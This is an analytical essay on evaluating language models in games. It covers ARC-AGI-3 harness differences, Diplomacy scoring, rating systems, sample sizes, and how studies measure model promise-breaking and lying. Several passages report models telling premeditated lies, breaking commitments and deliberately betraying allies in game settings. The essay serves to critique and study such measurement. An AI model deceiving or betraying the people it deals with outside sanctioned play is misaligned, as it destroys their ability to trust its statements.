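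OpenAI announced its new model in *GPT-6 Astra* and reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. According to a footnote, OpenAI used its own harness, with two settings changed to match real-world use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both that score and a best score of 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models.

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises the conversation when it grows too long, a process called compaction.

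OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

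ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points to about 80. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting barely matters, although the Standard results alone would suggest that Astra needs a great deal of reasoning to play well. The bottom row is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises by more than 60 points. Presumably much of that gain comes from the better record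 of past moves.

ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI counters that its models are trained to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that its products give them that access. Both arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI's score is the better guide to what a customer's agent could do. Although the Standard harness's conditions are the same for every model, they put models that rely on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage.

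There is good reason to distrust custom harnesses, mainly those built for a particular game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's two settings are general features that contain no hints about the puzzles. Version 3 of the Diplomacy prompt is closer to the hand-made harness because it contains strategic advice that a person worked out for one game.

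### What each design choice costs

A longer memory lets a player recall who betrayed it, but it also makes the prompt longer, and Duffy and colleagues found that orders succeeded less often as the prompt grew. Softmax's arena gives a player the last two game years of history and its own private notes, so a betrayal three game years ago influences the player only if it made a note of it. Summaries can also leave out such events, and when a model writes its own, the game also tests how well it takes notes.

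Limiting messages keeps matches affordable. Running the twenty benchmark games cost $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3, and every extra round of talks requires another request to each of the seven players. But a persuasive player has little time to win anyone over in a short negotiation, so these limits may make differences in negotiating skill look smaller than they are.

Giving a model tools makes its results harder to interpret. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a route finder and a program that predicted the patrols' movements. The foundation treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter. In Diplomacy, a model that could run code could simulate thousands of combinations of orders before choosing. It would probably play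 much better, but, as with Cicero, it would be harder to tell whether it won by negotiating or by calculating. Duffy and colleagues' harness already does a little of this calculation for the model by finding the shortest routes.

Listing the legal moves has a similar drawback, because a model that picks from a list hasn't shown that it knows the rules. The list is probably worth including in a study of negotiation, because researchers can learn little about a model's diplomacy if it can't write a valid order. A list that covered support for other powers' units would be even better, although it would make the prompt longer.

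The hardest choice is whether to give every model the same harness or let each laboratory use its own. A common harness can favour the models that suit it, while separate harnesses reward the company with the best engineers. ARC Prize now reports results from both, clearly labelled. Separating the two is harder in a seven-player game, since a model may lose because a rival had the better harness. Testing every combination of seven models with two harnesses each would take 128 line-ups, not counting changes of seat. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark offers a way to test fewer line-ups by keeping the six opponents and their harness fixed and varying only the harness of the model under test.

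## How playing strength is scored

The simplest way to score a Diplomacy match is to give the winner one point and everyone else nothing, but this discards most of the information about how the match went. A power destroyed in 1903 gets the same zero as one that held 17 centres when time ran out, and a match without a winner adds nothing to anyone's record. Seven equally good players would each win only one game in seven, so a win-or-loss record would carry about 0.59 bits of information per game, compared with 1 bit (the information in a fair coin toss) for an even two-player game.

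### Counting years and centres

Duffy and colleagues instead add up the year a player reached, the supply centres it held then and, if it won, the years that were left to play:

*Score* = *A* + *C* + *W* · (25 − *V*)

Years are numbered from 1900, and matches stop in 1925. *A* is the year a player was eliminated, or 25 if it never was, even if it won early. *C* is the player's number of centres, *W* is 1 if the player won and 0 otherwise, and *V* is the year of the victory.

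| Result | Year reached | Centres | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives to 1925 with 12 centres | 25 | 12 | 0 | 37 |
| Wins in 1920 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 5 | 48 |
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Winning adds little to a power's score. A victory in 1925 with 18 centres scores 43 and survival with 17 scores 42, although the models are prompted to accept nothing short of 18. Most of the points come from staying alive. A power that holds one centre until 1925 scores 26, two more than a power that built an empire and lost all of it in 1924. Cicero's league squared the number of centres, which gave survivors with few centres much less credit. Twelve centres were worth four times as much as 6 in that league, while the two scores here would be 37 and 31.

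Averages can also hide how a model plays. A model that survives every game with 16 centres averages 41, and so does a model that wins half its games in 1915 and survives to the end of the others with four centres.

### Fixing the seat and the opponents

Every model on Duffy and colleagues' benchmark plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small. Since the country and the opponents are always the same, any difference between two models' average scores comes from the models or from chance.

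Testing a model only as France gives a narrow measure of its strength. In the games among copies of Cicero, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres, and a model that does well in France's sheltered corner might do badly as Austria, which has neighbours on every side. Playing 20 games in each of the seven seats would take 140 games and cost about $1,750 for o3, compared with $250 for 20 games in one seat.

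Smaller games make it practical to rotate players through the seats. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), 12 model set-ups play ten three-player board games, and each set-up takes each seat four times per game. How much rotation matters depends on the game. Among the games that Plomecka and colleagues run, the first player can force a win in Four in a Row, while White has only a small advantage in chess.

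The fixed opponents are also weak, so the score mostly reflects how quickly a model can beat poor players. Kimi-K2 came second on the benchmark with aggressive play. In a separate match, it played Turkey while o3 played neighbouring Russia. When o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended the city. By the autumn of 1905 it had no centres left, a result that would score 5 on the benchmark's scale. This was only one match, but it is a reason not to use the benchmark to predict games among strong players.

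Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, made the opposition weaker still. Each model played France, without negotiation, against six powers that never moved or built anything. A human player won in 8 game years. OpenAI's o1-preview took 7, o1 took 10 and GPT-4o took 16, while seven other models hadn't won after 20. The test doesn't measure diplomacy, but it shows which models could conquer an undefended map and, unlike the Devstral-Small games, it includes a human result for comparison.

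### The ranking in 2025

Duffy and colleagues' procedure produced this ranking in mid-2025. The last column gives each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

| Model | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
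| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

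France starts with three centres, so a model that survived to 1925 without gaining or losing any would score 28. Gemma's score of 29.4 is barely above that.

The top six models' scores are too close to rank them. o3 leads Llama 3.3 by 3.1 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points. All six are clearly better than the bottom five, and Qwen3-235B falls somewhere in between. The scores therefore supported the conclusion that o3 plays Diplomacy better than Mistral-Small, but calling o3 the best player was a guess even in 2025.

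The correlation between the models' Arena ratings and their Diplomacy scores is 0.65, which Duffy and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark ranks models by their real abilities. That reading seems fair but generous. The Arena ratings account for only about 42% of the variation in the Diplomacy scores, and with just 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Llama 3.3, for example, has the lowest Arena rating of the 12 but finished sixth in Diplomacy. However, a perfect correlation would make the benchmark redundant, because the Arena ratings would already provide the same information.

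### Elo ratings

Chatbot Arena's figures are on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A's rating is *d* points above player B's, A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each win 50% of their games against each other, and a player with a 100-point lead should win 64%. Two models that met in a hidden-role game were 430 points apart. The stronger model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−430/400)), or about 92%, of their games, and the weaker model roughly one in thirteen.

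In the classic Elo system, a player's rating changes after every game by *K* · (*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual result and *E* is the expected one. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses this system to rank AI agents, with *K* set at 32. A player with an expected result of 0.92 then gains about 2.5 points for winning and loses about 29.5 for losing.

Constant updating suits people, whose skill changes over the years, but a fixed version of a model doesn't improve between matches. Plomecka and colleagues therefore fit all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, so the order of the matches makes no difference. Each player has a strength γ, and A beats B with probability γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B)). Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of γ by 400 converts it to the Elo scale, where a 430-point lead is a strength ratio of about 12 to 1. To combine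 ten games in one ranking, they also give each game the same total weight, so that a game with thousands of quick matches doesn't dominate it.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model in their chess tournament to 0, which put Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325. That number can't be compared with a human club player's rating, because the two scales have different zero points.

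### Teams, crowds and circles

Elo's formula assumes two players whose chances depend only on the difference between their ratings, which is not true of many games in this field.

In a team game, a model may win because of its teammates or its role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that raw win rates in Werewolf therefore mix skill with luck, so they used about 31,500 games to estimate each model's contribution in each role separately. A single rating also doesn't show how a model performs on each team. On Clocktower Radio, a website that has pairs of models play mirrored games of Blood on the Clocktower, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have nearly equal ratings, at 1747 and 1743. But Kimi wins 76% of its games on the Good team and 74% on the Evil team, while MiMo wins 88% and 58%. The Evil win rates are more relevant to deception, although with 34 and 26 matches, the difference between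 them could be luck.

Games with more than two players need a way to turn a finishing order into ratings. One option is to split the result into pairs and record who finished ahead in each. A seven-player match yields 21 pairs, but they are not 21 independent results, since one betrayal can drop a player below all six others at once. Plomecka and colleagues' scheduling software mistakenly counted each match in their two team games as four results, so it overstated how many matches it had saved.

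*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* reports Elo ratings and the share of opponents each player outranked. In Diplomacy, the runner-up outranks five of its six opponents, so it would score 83% however many supply centres it held.

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) rated players of a four-player card game of auctions and bluffs with TrueSkill, a system built for games with more than two players that gives each player an estimated skill and an uncertainty. TrackerAgent, a simple card-counting program, rated slightly higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 28.7 to 28.0, because it won 54% of its games and Gemini won 45%. Yet Gemini had the higher median score, 3,930 points to 3,550. Which of them plays better depends on whether winning or scoring matters more, and the uncertainties are wide enough that the order of their ratings could flip. Results also depended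 on the opponents. In games with two copies of TrackerAgent, only Gemini 3 Flash still won most of the time.

A single rating scale can't represent cyclic results. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If they all play equally often, all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match. If the organisers then schedule more games between A and B, A's rating rises although A hasn't changed.

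It's unclear how often language models form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *SocialGym* (2026) checked whether ratings across 18 competitive games depended on which opponents a model faced. In 21 of 25 combinations of a model and a group of opponents, the win rate was within two percentage points of Elo's prediction. This supports the overall ranking, but the check pools many games and groups opponents together, so a circle among three models in one game could easily cancel out.

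### What small samples can establish

Suppose a model wins 10 of 20 games. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is therefore roughly plus or minus 22 points, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. In a two-player game, that range corresponds to about 164 Elo points below the opponent to 164 above, so the model could be clearly worse or clearly better than its opponent.

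Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games, so precise scores are expensive. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 games, which would cost $4,800 for one model in one seat at o3's price of $12.50 per Diplomacy game.

Large effects show up much sooner, such as Devstral-Small's rise from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10 with a better prompt. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap like that would arise if the prompt made no difference. The model won 12 of the 20 games, and there are 125,970 ways to choose which 12. In 1,245 of them, three or fewer of the wins come with the old prompt. Doubling this to include equally large gaps in the other direction gives a probability (*p*) of about 0.02.

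The new prompt almost certainly helped, but ten games per prompt are too few to show by how much. The true win rate could plausibly have been as high as 60% under the old prompt and as low as 60% under the new one. With 5 wins under the old prompt and 8 under the new one, *p* would have been about 0.35, too high to conclude that the new prompt helped.

A ranking of twelve models contains 66 pairs, and if all twelve were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% significance threshold would still flag about three pairs as different. A striking gap picked out of a long table therefore needs more evidence than a gap the researchers set out to test.

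Researchers can also compare models using fewer matches. Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler calculates, for each pair of models, the confidence that one is stronger than the other. If the estimated difference is two standard errors, for instance, the confidence is about 98%. Once confidence passes 95%, the scheduler assigns fewer new matches to that pair and leaves more for pairs still in doubt. This saved about 62% of the matches. The drawback is that a pair may pass the threshold long before there are enough matches to show how much stronger one model is.

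### Replaying a single turn

Duffy and colleagues replay one frozen phase of a match 30 to 120 times, a method they call Critical State Analysis. It uses about an eightieth of the processing that whole matches take. Running 120 replays costs less than $10 and reduces the margin of error on a yes-or-no outcome to about 9 percentage points.

The method works best for questions that can be settled by looking at the next set of orders. If England has promised to support the French attack on Burgundy, a hundred replays will show how often England writes the order, but not whether keeping the promise helps it. The benefit might be an ally in 1908, and the replay stops long before then. For the same reason, a model that sacrifices a centre now to win two later appears to have blundered.

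Duffy and colleagues found in replays that models play better when the prompt leaves out the record of earlier orders. Over a whole match, the same omission could make it harder for a model to notice that a neighbour has been moving towards its border for three years. Replays can't reveal that harm, so an improvement found this way still needs to be tested in full games.

Replaying one position a hundred times shows precisely what a model does in that position, but not what it would do with a different map, different rivalries between players or a different country. Replaying ten positions ten times each would be more useful because it would show how the model plays across a range of positions, though the results would be less precise.

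### Taking the talk away

Duffy and colleagues compared their two leading models in games with negotiation (full-press) and without it (no-press) to separate negotiation from tactics. Without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (*p* = 0.021), but its lead was only 0.65 when the models could negotiate (*p* = 0.79).

They had expected a result like this. o3 stayed on good terms with the other powers even when its army was large, and they suspected that friendship made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. Without those friendships, the better tactician pulls ahead.

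The numbers don't establish this explanation. A clear lead in one condition and an unclear lead in the other do not amount to a clear difference between the conditions. The margin of error on the 0.65 is nearly 5 points, so o3's real lead with negotiation could well have been 3.1 too. The lead shrank by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 estimated from the reported *p*-values, and chance alone could easily produce such a change. Switching off communication also silences all seven players. If o3 does better in the quiet games, that might be because it has no allies to hold back from attacking, or because its six opponents can no longer coordinate against it. Muting only the model under test would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

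Yao and colleagues found a much larger effect. They divided the seven powers among two to five models and ran each line-up once without negotiation and once with it. This table gives the tested model's final number of supply centres without and with negotiation, in that order.

| Models in the game | Powers the tested model ran | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
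| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

o1 did worse in all four line-ups once negotiation was allowed, while the other two models usually did a little better. Yao and colleagues conclude that intense social interaction can disrupt the planning of an otherwise capable model.

Each cell represents only one game, so any single number could be a fluke. If negotiation made no difference, all four changes would still go in the same direction one time in eight. The size of the drops makes luck a less plausible explanation, and o1 probably did do worse with negotiation in this set-up.

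The reason is less clear. Negotiation doesn't seem to have disrupted o1's planning, since its orders succeeded more often when the models could talk. With four models in the game, its moves succeeded 85% of the time with negotiation and 70% without, and its attacks 83% and 44%. But with negotiation it made far fewer attacks, 12 instead of 64, while its moves fell only from 161 to 75. A smaller army would explain fewer orders overall, but not why attacks fell so much further than moves. In a separate set of games, o1 also sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, the highest ratio of the six models. It may have planned well but talked itself into keeping the peace, much as Duffy and colleagues suspected of o3. Or perhaps the other models used their messages to team up against it.

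In simpler games, communication tends to help. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compared repeated two-player games with and without messages. Messages cut the rate at which agents switched between actions from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised the average payoff in all four games. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who, without messages, kept retaliating out of step until both permanently stopped cooperating. In a game with messages, two agents whose cooperation also broke down agreed to start again and were cooperating two rounds later.

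These results are consistent with those from Diplomacy. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can both earn more by agreeing to cooperate, so talk can raise the average score. But Diplomacy has a fixed total of 34 centres, so another player could keep any centre that o1 failed to take.

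## How promises, lies and persuasion are measured

Suppose England writes to France, "Germany has offered me nothing. My army in Gascony will support you into Burgundy." When the players reveal their orders, the English army has held and the French attack has failed. England has broken a promise, in that its next orders did not match what it said it would do. But neither France nor a researcher who has only the messages and moves can tell why.

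| What happened out of sight | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Germany had already offered England Belgium in return for a hold, and England had accepted | Two lies: a false statement about Germany, and a promise England never meant to keep |
| Germany made the offer after England had written to France, and England accepted | A change of plan |
| England tried to give the support but named the wrong French army, so the harness replaced the order with a hold | A blunder |

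Unlike the blunder, the lie and the change of plan both led to a betrayal, because England deliberately let down an ally. A player can also make a false statement without breaking a promise. If England had taken Germany's offer and then supported France anyway, it would have kept its word to France but still have lied about Germany. A language model may also write a promise without having any plan that the promise could match or contradict.

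To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask the sender at the time, compare the promise with the orders that follow, or read what a model wrote privately before it acted.

### Asking the sender

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 messages from twelve online games between people. The players wrote to each other through a chat bot, which delivered each message only after its sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. The researchers defined lying for the players as saying something one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener. In practice, the label also covered deliberate omissions and long messages that mixed one lie with several truths.

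Each player received at least $40 for finishing a game, and a $10 prize went to whoever told the most lies that others believed. Because the prize could have inflated the number of lies, the researchers kept it small and checked for players who marked more than about a fifth of their messages as lies, but found none.

People rarely lied, even in a game famous for backstabbing. In the nine games that the researchers used to train lie detectors, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages (4.5%) as lies. Recipients suspected 566 messages, but mostly not the same ones. Peskov and colleagues write that people spot 93.9% of lies, but this must be the share of all messages that recipients judged correctly, because they also report that people scored only 22.5 out of 100 for detecting lies in particular. That score (F1) is the number of lies caught divided by the average of the number told and the number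 suspected. In the nine training games, it would correspond to catching about 130 of the 591 lies. A recipient who believed every message in those games would have judged 95.5% of them correctly.

A few lies can still decide a game. In one match, senders marked only 8% of their messages as lies. Italy persuaded England to turn on its long-standing ally Germany, and then attacked England. When the four remaining opponents united against Italy, it told each of them separately that it would accept a five-way draw. They believed it, and Italy knocked out Austria.

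The sender's label is the best available evidence of what a person intended, but it records only their intention at the moment of sending. If England had meant its message and changed its mind later, it would have correctly labelled the message truthful, and France would still have lost the battle. The labels therefore identify lies but miss many broken promises. They are also harder to obtain from a language model. A harness can ask the model whether it is lying, but the model's answer may also be dishonest.

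### Comparing promises with orders

Duffy and colleagues compared what models promised with what they ordered next. They tracked four models, each playing France in eight games, and used two instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges.

The first judge picked out the promises in France's messages. Its instructions defined promises as explicit commitments ("I will"), conditional offers, and suggestions that began with "Let's" or "We should". It sorted them into four types: defence (non-aggression or protection), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support (mainly backing another power's units). When it found several candidates, only the one it was most confident about counted. The second judge then compared the promises with France's orders for the same turn. A promise was broken if France attacked the other party, helped someone else attack it, or failed to give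 promised help.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average rate of broken promises, at 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 had the highest, at 51.2%. The rates varied far more by type of promise than by model:

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
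| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These percentages can't be compared with the 4.5% for people, because Peskov and colleagues measured lies as a share of all messages, while Duffy and colleagues measured broken promises as a share of promises.

The judges are a weak point. Duffy and colleagues ran three on a sample of 50 messages, and they agreed 84% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

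κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported κ was 0.5, which implies that chance alone would have produced 68% agreement and that the judges got halfway from there to perfect agreement, a level usually considered moderate. But all three judges were GPT-4o, set to different levels of randomness, so the test measures how consistently GPT-4o answers, not how often it is right. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked the broken commitments that their own software had flagged in Cicero's games, only about half were real.

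Each model also played only eight games. Kimi-K2 broke its promises at a similar rate in every game, but the other three models' rates varied a good deal from game to game, so the order of the models in the middle may be due to chance.

### Is "betrayal" the right word?

Duffy and colleagues call these figures betrayal rates. They suggest that models are beginning to understand the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, since the models make promises that are easy to keep and break the ones that would most limit their freedom.

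A more mundane explanation is that promises of support are harder to carry out. France can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to write one particular order correctly, working from its own summary of the talks and without a list of the ways it could support other powers' units. A model can easily forget a promise of support or get the order wrong, but it is much less likely to break a promise of neutrality by accident.

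Habit could produce the same pattern. Under the basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold more than half the time. Even if its promises had no influence on its orders, it would break most promises of joint attacks, because its units would usually be holding or moving somewhere else, and it would keep most promises of neutrality. It actually broke 78% of its offence promises and 23% of its neutrality promises, which fits this explanation. To find out whether the promises mattered, the researchers would have to measure how often a model gives the same order in the same position when it hasn't promised anything.

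Invalid orders alone can't account for rates this high. The highest rate of invalid orders for any model was 14%, which would explain only 14 of the 74 percentage points for Qwen3's promises of support. The error rate is probably higher for orders supporting a foreign unit than for orders in general, but nobody has reported it separately.

Many valid support orders fail too. About half of the orders to support a move failed, usually because an attack cut the support or dislodged the supporting unit, or because the order was legal but had no effect. For instance, England might support a move that France never makes. A careful judge would count such a promise as kept, since England wrote the order. But the second judge had no instructions about failed orders, and it could attribute a broken promise to survival pressure, opportunism, long-term strategy or chaos, but not to error.

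The first judge's broad definition of a promise probably raises the rates as well. If France proposes "Let's attack Germany together" and the other player declines, France breaks no promise by not attacking. The same goes for "If you move to Tyrolia, I'll support you" when the other player doesn't move there. The second judge's instructions don't mention rejected proposals or unmet conditions.

The difference between Kimi-K2 and Gemini is better supported. They broke promises of joint attacks at nearly the same rate, and most of the gap comes from promises of defence and neutrality. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often, but if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. A miswritten order leaves the unit where it is, so it is unlikely to break a promise of neutrality. Kimi-K2 broke 30% of its neutrality promises and Gemini 10%,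 so Kimi-K2 probably chose to break promises more often.

All the models broke promises to neighbours more often than promises to distant powers. Duffy and colleagues point out that neighbours are natural early allies who later become competitors. Neighbours are also the only players within reach. France cannot attack Turkey in 1901, so keeping a promise not to attack is no evidence of honesty. A better measure would count only the promises that a model had the chance to break. It would be better still to separate out those the model would have gained by breaking, as DeepMind's patient contract-breaking agent showed.

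The tracking also misses slow betrayals, because it checks only the next set of orders. In the autumn of 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies. In return, it offered to send a French army to Tuscany and to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy did everything France asked. In the spring of 1908, France invaded Italy, and Kimi-K2 wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy". This is the clearest betrayal that Duffy and colleagues describe, yet the tracker would presumably have marked the 1906 promise as kept, since the army went to Tuscany. The diary shows that the attack was deliberate, but not whether Kimi-K2 already intended to attack when it made the offer.

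### Promises in simpler games

Broken promises are easier to study in games where players have only a few options and can't misspell an order. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six single-round games. In one, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each person chooses either a cheap or an expensive dish. The expensive dish is the better choice for each diner, since the others pay most of the extra cost, but everyone does better if they all choose the cheap one.

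The researchers gave a model the rules, the choice it had supposedly announced and the choices the others had announced, and told it to maximise its payout. They tested every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players, asked each question five times, and took the most common answer. On average, the models made a different choice from the one announced in 56.6% of cases. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

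Shi and colleagues also sorted the departures by who would gain if everyone else did as announced. The last column shows how often models took each kind of opportunity when it existed.

| Type | Effect on the player | Effect on the group | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Harm | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No gain | Benefit | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No benefit | 19.3% |

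The models were thus about half as likely to take an opportunity that hurt the others. This partly reflects the games, because every profitable departure is selfish in the diner's dilemma and none is in some other games. The sabotage may often be a failed gamble. In the volunteer's dilemma, all players take a large loss unless at least one volunteers to accept a cost. A player who backs out hoping that someone else will step in counts as a saboteur if nobody else had announced that they would volunteer.

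Shi and colleagues call every departure from an announcement a lie, which uses the word too loosely, because the models never made these promises. The researchers wrote the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. Each model's prompt included the announcement as if the model had already made it, so the model had no chance to make it sincerely or insincerely.

The overall rates are also close to what a player would get by ignoring its own announcement. Such a player would depart from its announcement half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, for an average of 66.7%. This is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate at every group size. Most of the other models had somewhat lower rates, either because the announcement had some influence on them or because they were worse at finding the most profitable move.

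Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate 20,428 written explanations from the models on a five-point scale. The lowest score went to explanations that never mentioned the announcement, and the highest to those that considered, for example, whether anyone would notice the model departing from it. For most models, most explanations scored low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payout without reflection, rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. That seems right, although the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and a short explanation can leave out a lot.

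### Comparing the plan with the announcement

A follow-up by largely the same researchers, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. Each round, every player first wrote down privately what it intended to do and what it would announce. The players then made their announcements in turn, saw all of them, and chose their actions.

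This lets the researchers compare a player's planned, announced and final actions. A player breaks its commitment if its final action differs from the one it announced. The researchers call the deception premeditated if the player announced something other than its plan and then followed the plan. England's lie about Burgundy would fall into this group. If the player announced its plan but then acted differently, it changed its mind after speaking.

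When all five players were copies of the same model, the rate of broken commitments depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (tragedy of the commons) | 98.6% (El Farol bar) |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the least effort that anyone makes, so players have good reason to want to be believed. In the El Farol game, going to a bar is enjoyable only when fewer than half the group goes, so a player has a reason to announce that it is going to keep the others away. Because these incentives differ, it makes little sense to call any of these models honest or dishonest without naming the game.

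Where models broke the most commitments, more than 90% of the cases were premeditated, so most of these were lies in the strict sense. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken commitments were premeditated. It usually announced what it planned to do and then did something else. This may have been sensible, because it had just seen the other players' announcements, and there is no need to volunteer if somebody else is going to.

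Even a premeditated lie may hurt nobody. In the diner's dilemma, Llama and GPT-5.2 broke their commitments at almost the same rate, 98.4% and 96.7% of the time. But the Llama players announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which earned each of them about $2.99 a round. The GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2.00. Only the GPT-5.2 players were exploiting the others' restraint, or trying to.

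The rate at which players broke commitments also changed as they gained experience. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke every commitment in the first round and 6% in the second, then settled between 12% and 28%. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% in the first round to more than 33% by the fifth. A single-round test would have made Claude look much worse than it was over ten rounds, and GPT-5.2 somewhat better.

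The private plans call for the same caution as any other text a model writes, so Shi and colleagues describe the premeditation as self-reported. Asking a model separately for its intended action and its planned announcement may also influence it, by hinting that the two could differ. Duffy and colleagues give a similar hint when their harness prompts a model to say whether it intends to keep its agreements. These hints are a much weaker push towards deception than the roles in Blood on the Clocktower, which require one team to mislead the other (Patel, 2026, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*).

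### Which messages change minds

Counting lies doesn't show whether they work. Duffy and colleagues tested this with a game position set in 1920, in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one round of talks to improve its standing, using a method the researchers assigned. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey in separate runs, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. The researchers ran each of six methods 20 times per persuader, and counted a success whenever another power raised its rating of Turkey above "enemy".

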